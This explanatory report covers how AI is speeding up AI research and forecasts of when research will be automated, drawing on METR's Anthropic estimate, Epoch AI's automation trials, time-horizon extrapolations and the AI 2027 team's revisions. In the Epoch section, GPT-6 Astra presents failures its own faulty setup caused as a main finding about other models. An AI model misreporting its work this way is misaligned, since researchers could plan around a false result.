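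To meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, as Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

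Because expected progress counts, Anthropic could reach the threshold before its models' scores are rising twice as fast. But the threshold uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, while METR compared the past year with an average that may include an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

In its September post, OpenAI discusses only the danger threshold for cyber capabilities, and reaching the intern goal does not by itself show how much faster the company's research is moving. Google DeepMind's acceleration level does not specify how large the speedup must be, so a doubling like the one METR estimated would presumably qualify, but DeepMind's automation level would require agents that could replace whole teams.

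### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. The agents have to gather background information themselves and use the same kinds of tools as an employee. Staff judge the result against a list of requirements that a human colleague's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the agent.

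In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. A manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes, and someone would then have had to find the faults as well as fix them.

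In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as one of its main findings about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. The mistake would be easy to miss because the program had run properly and the numbers were real. A researcher who read only the summary might have planned the next month's work around this false finding.

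The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's charts but still put far too much information into one graphic, while the organisation's designer made a clean and simple one.

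Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which METR based its measurement of Anthropic. A company's models can therefore rise quickly on the index and still produce work that a colleague would have to correct.

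The tests probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on most first attempts, Epoch AI removed that task from its tests and partly automated it in daily work. A test that drops each task once agents master it will only contain tasks they have not mastered. Epoch AI is one small organisation that mostly studies AI and writes about it, so its results are better evidence about planning and explaining research than about training a leading model, where the companies' agents have much more practice.

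### Working faster with people still in charge

METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers mentioned "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore came mainly from people working with AI, and Cotra has estimated how much faster those people must be working.

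Cotra's calculation recognises that models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to account for half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods accounted for two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

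If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods and have an elasticity of 1, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Staff reported a similar figure of 12 times in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support because both numbers are very rough.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. If it is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, extra labour could at most double the pace. Agents could then explain an acceleration of 2.5 or three times only if they also made experiments need less computing or chose better ones. So if METR is right about AI's share, the strictest version of the computing bottleneck is probably wrong, at least for the past year at Anthropic.

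Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. They still decide how to use those days. A speed-up of this kind could grow for some time without giving agents any more authority, and no one could tell from the number alone whether they had gained any.

In the five-person project, the same people would still make every major decision, but they could finish sooner. Suppose they spend 130 of the project's 650 working days choosing the idea, deciding which experiments to run and judging the results, and agents cut the other 520 days of human work to 200. The total falls to 330 days, so the team finishes in about three months instead of six, unless training runs delay it.

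## How many years remain: the forecasts and their record

Forecasts published in 2026 for when research, or professional work in general, will be automated range from 2027 to about 2050. Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different milestones, starting from different measurements, and making different assumptions about whether recent progress will continue.

### What each forecast dates

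Some of the shortest timetables come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI companies automating their research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on it than have the world's best human team with no AI.

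Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, estimated in October what Google DeepMind would report about its own models. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the longest timetable. For that paper, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

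| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| FutureSearch | Google DeepMind reports that a model has crossed an alert threshold for machine-learning research | About 30% by the end of 2027 |
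| Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Clark | A leading model can train its own successor with no human involved | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, assuming it happens this century |
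| AI experts | The same | Median 2050, on the same assumption |

The superhuman AI researcher milestone comes closest to replacing a team, but its definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could reach that milestone and still keep its researchers, because people and AI together might do better than either alone.

Legg's 65% and FutureSearch's 30% are compatible, even though they concern the same company and nearly the same period. A typical person can't do machine-learning research, so a model could meet Legg's definition without crossing the research threshold. For FutureSearch's forecast to come true, Google DeepMind would also have to test for the crossing and publish the result. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company said the model had reached neither of its critical levels for AI research.

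The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is much broader than research. One occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay it, even if AI had replaced research teams years earlier. But the different definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. Lifland and colleagues forecast a milestone about as demanding as the institute's, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, about twenty years before the panel's medians.

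Forecasters can also disagree about whether a milestone has already happened. After OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September, FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied the forecasting question about such an intern. The question required an "autonomous" system, while OpenAI's intern works under human direction.

### Extrapolating from time horizons

If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, a short formula gives the time until they reach any chosen length:

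months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current)

Going from 40 hours, a working week, to 2,000 hours, a working year, is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). That would take about 23 months at four months per doubling and about 40 months at seven.

Based on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, 40 hours is a reasonable starting point, since recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week. If the latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year in about 20 months, around July 2028. The date would be slightly earlier if counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra, which came out before METR published its results.

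That date is for a 50% success rate. Under METR's logistic curve, a success rate of p requires log₂(p/(1 − p))/b more doublings, where b is the steepness of the curve. The table uses b = 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Target | Success rate | Doublings from a 40-hour horizon | Months, if each takes 3.6 | Months, if each takes 4 | Months, if each takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
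| One working month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.1 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 5.6 | 20 | 23 | 40 |
| One working year | 80% | 8.0 | 29 | 32 | 56 |
| One working year | 95% | 10.6 | 38 | 42 | 74 |
| The five-person project (5,200 hours) | 50% | 7.0 | 25 | 28 | 49 |
| The five-person project | 80% | 9.3 | 34 | 37 | 65 |

The dates in the table range from mid-2027 to early 2033, although every row starts from the same measurement. The required success rate affects the date more than project size does. Raising it from 50% to 95% on a year-long task adds 18 months at the fastest doubling time, while going from one person's year of work to the whole five-person project adds five months.

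The trend might also change. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months for another year and then returned to seven, models would reach a working year in 28 months instead of 20. Growth could slow this way if companies have already used up the easiest gains from reinforcement learning. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would get there in 16 months.

Later doublings could come faster, because someone who can manage a two-year project may need little extra skill to manage a four-year one. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would be able to complete tasks of unlimited length after 36 months. A small change in the assumed shape of the curve therefore has a very large effect on long-range forecasts.

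The starting horizon affects the forecast date less than one might expect. Naam put OpenAI's internal horizon on 1 September at about 12 minutes for 80% success, less than a hundredth of the METR-style figure. Going from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 13.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach 2,000 hours in September 2030, about a year and a half later than in the table's 80% row. If each takes seven months, they would reach it in mid-2034. The later date is more consistent with Naam's finding that the internal horizon has been growing more slowly than METR's.

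Data on long tasks is also limited. When METR updated its tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Nobody knows how long a task AI systems would need to complete before they could replace a research team. If agents fail because they choose poor questions, forecasters can't use task length to predict when they will choose better ones.

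### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their forecasts

By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date to 2028, and other team members expected later dates. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

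The group has since moved its forecasts later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full coding automation about three to five years later, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled automated research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

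Part of that change came from one judgement. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, the group had acknowledged serious problems with using time horizons at all. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three methods gave similar dates.

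The simplest version of the method they prefer assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

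The present speed-up from AI is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a present speed-up of 1.2 times would put his forecast at May 2029, and 4 times would put it at September 2027.

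The three authors' overall forecasts for the automated coder in August show how much room for disagreement this leaves:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and Halstead differed from Kokotajlo much more about how late the milestone might come than about how early.

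### What changed in November

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason why the group's forecasters all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given that milestone an even chance before 2029. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7 times, and they tried several ways of projecting this forward:

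| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in research speed for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI automates | Late 2027 |
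| Continuing the trend in staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic's benchmark scores rose for another reason, such as the new training method that nostalgebraist proposes, several of the dates would be wrong. Projecting the automation trend also assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which sceptics deny.

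The estimate also conflicted with the group's own model. Even the most aggressive of its August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong but could not determine why.

A surprising measurement can be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were not. Someone who had given it a 4% chance beforehand should then have raised that only to about 14%. Lifland and colleagues had good reasons not to trust the 4% that much, but a large change after one heavily redacted report shows that the model had resolved little of the uncertainty.

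### Critics and replies

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with actual events and found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's year of automation begins 21 months after its publication and ends after 32, so at 65% of the pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

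Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores, data-centre construction and other measures with no direct link to what AI does in practice. On the group's own figures, the speed-up in research from AI was only 17% of what had been predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not that it can do research.

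METR's report is a better answer to this criticism. If its estimate is right, the acceleration caused by AI went from far behind the scenario to about five months ahead of it within the same year. But the group has little basis for precise dates if its forecast for the measure closest to automated research was first much too fast and then too slow.

Naam objects that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Those ratios don't directly refute the November forecast, which relies mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic. A defender of the forecast could reply that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies, and Naam has little data from Anthropic to test this. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing success rates on the tasks its staff assign, as OpenAI has.

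### How past forecasts turned out

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
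|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
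| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd had expected faster AI progress than most forecasters but still badly underestimated it in mathematics, giving AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to find something new. Sceptics now expect a similar gap between scored tasks and open-ended research.

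Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on METR's RE-Bench. Their one clear miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the best result was 82%.

### How much to correct for past errors

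Errors in forecasting an exponential trend look smaller when expressed in time. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Models had reached roughly 40 hours by November. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed 24 hours around early September, seven or eight months after the forecast instead of the 11 or 12 Cotra expected.

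A forecast about AI research itself was wrong by a similar proportion. Transformer cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers expected AI to be able to download and fine-tune an open language model on its own as early as 2028. Agents were doing this on PostTrainBench by spring 2026, in about half the expected time.

These two cases suggest dividing the remaining time by 1.5 to 2, which would shorten a forecast of ten years until agents replace research teams to five to seven. This correction is probably too large, because it assumes that forecasters underestimate progress in judgement as much as they have underestimated progress in other skills. Nearly all the underestimates concern work that a program or an expert can check, and forecasters who expected little economic change have been right so far.

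If the forecaster expects engineering to take four of the ten years and judgement the other six, correcting only the engineering estimate shortens the total to between eight and nine years. If judgement is difficult mainly because good training signals are scarce, as sceptics argue, there is no strong reason to shorten the other six. The results in mathematics are a reason for less confidence in that view, since many people had also expected original proofs to require something AI lacked.

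Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. By the end of 2025, Todd had stopped assuming a return to the slower trend, and became more accurate. Lifland and colleagues have already made their dates earlier, so moving them again would count some of the same evidence twice. The case for adjusting the Forecasting Research Institute's dates is stronger, because it polled its panel in April and May, before most of the results in mathematics and before METR's report on Anthropic.

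Company forecasts need the opposite adjustment, toward later dates. Todd's rule of thumb is that things company leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. OpenAI announced its March 2028 target 29 months ahead, so taking three times as long, the top of Todd's range, would move it to early 2033. But a rule based on short forecasts may not work for long ones, and OpenAI says it met its intern goal on schedule.

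### If companies or governments slow down

Most of the dates describe what would be technically possible if companies kept going at full speed. Lifland and colleagues state this condition in their August forecasts, and their November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone gives a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assuming no such slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their overall chance is about 53%.

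OpenAI's experience in July and August 2026 shows that a short pause at one company may change little. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning and the restrictions on Astra may have delayed one line of models by some weeks, but other research continued, and researchers soon found other uses for nearly all the chips freed by the August restrictions.

A lasting slowdown would matter far more. If rules or safety checks halved the pace of progress from November 2026, the wait until models could complete a year-long task would grow from 20 months to 41, moving the date from mid-2028 to spring 2030. Lifland and colleagues want companies to stop for longer than that if necessary, starting with an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher before using it to build its successors.

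In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill.

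A ban on recursive self-improvement would directly target automated research teams, but lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement to require. Agents could still do nearly all the work if the law only required a person to approve each project, while requiring people to design every experiment would prohibit some of what companies already do. FutureSearch puts the chance of a binding legal restriction by 2031 at 20%.

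Political forecasts of this kind deserve less trust than forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Extending a trend line worked well for benchmark scores, but no similar trend line exists for how Congress will respond to an accident or a wave of job losses.
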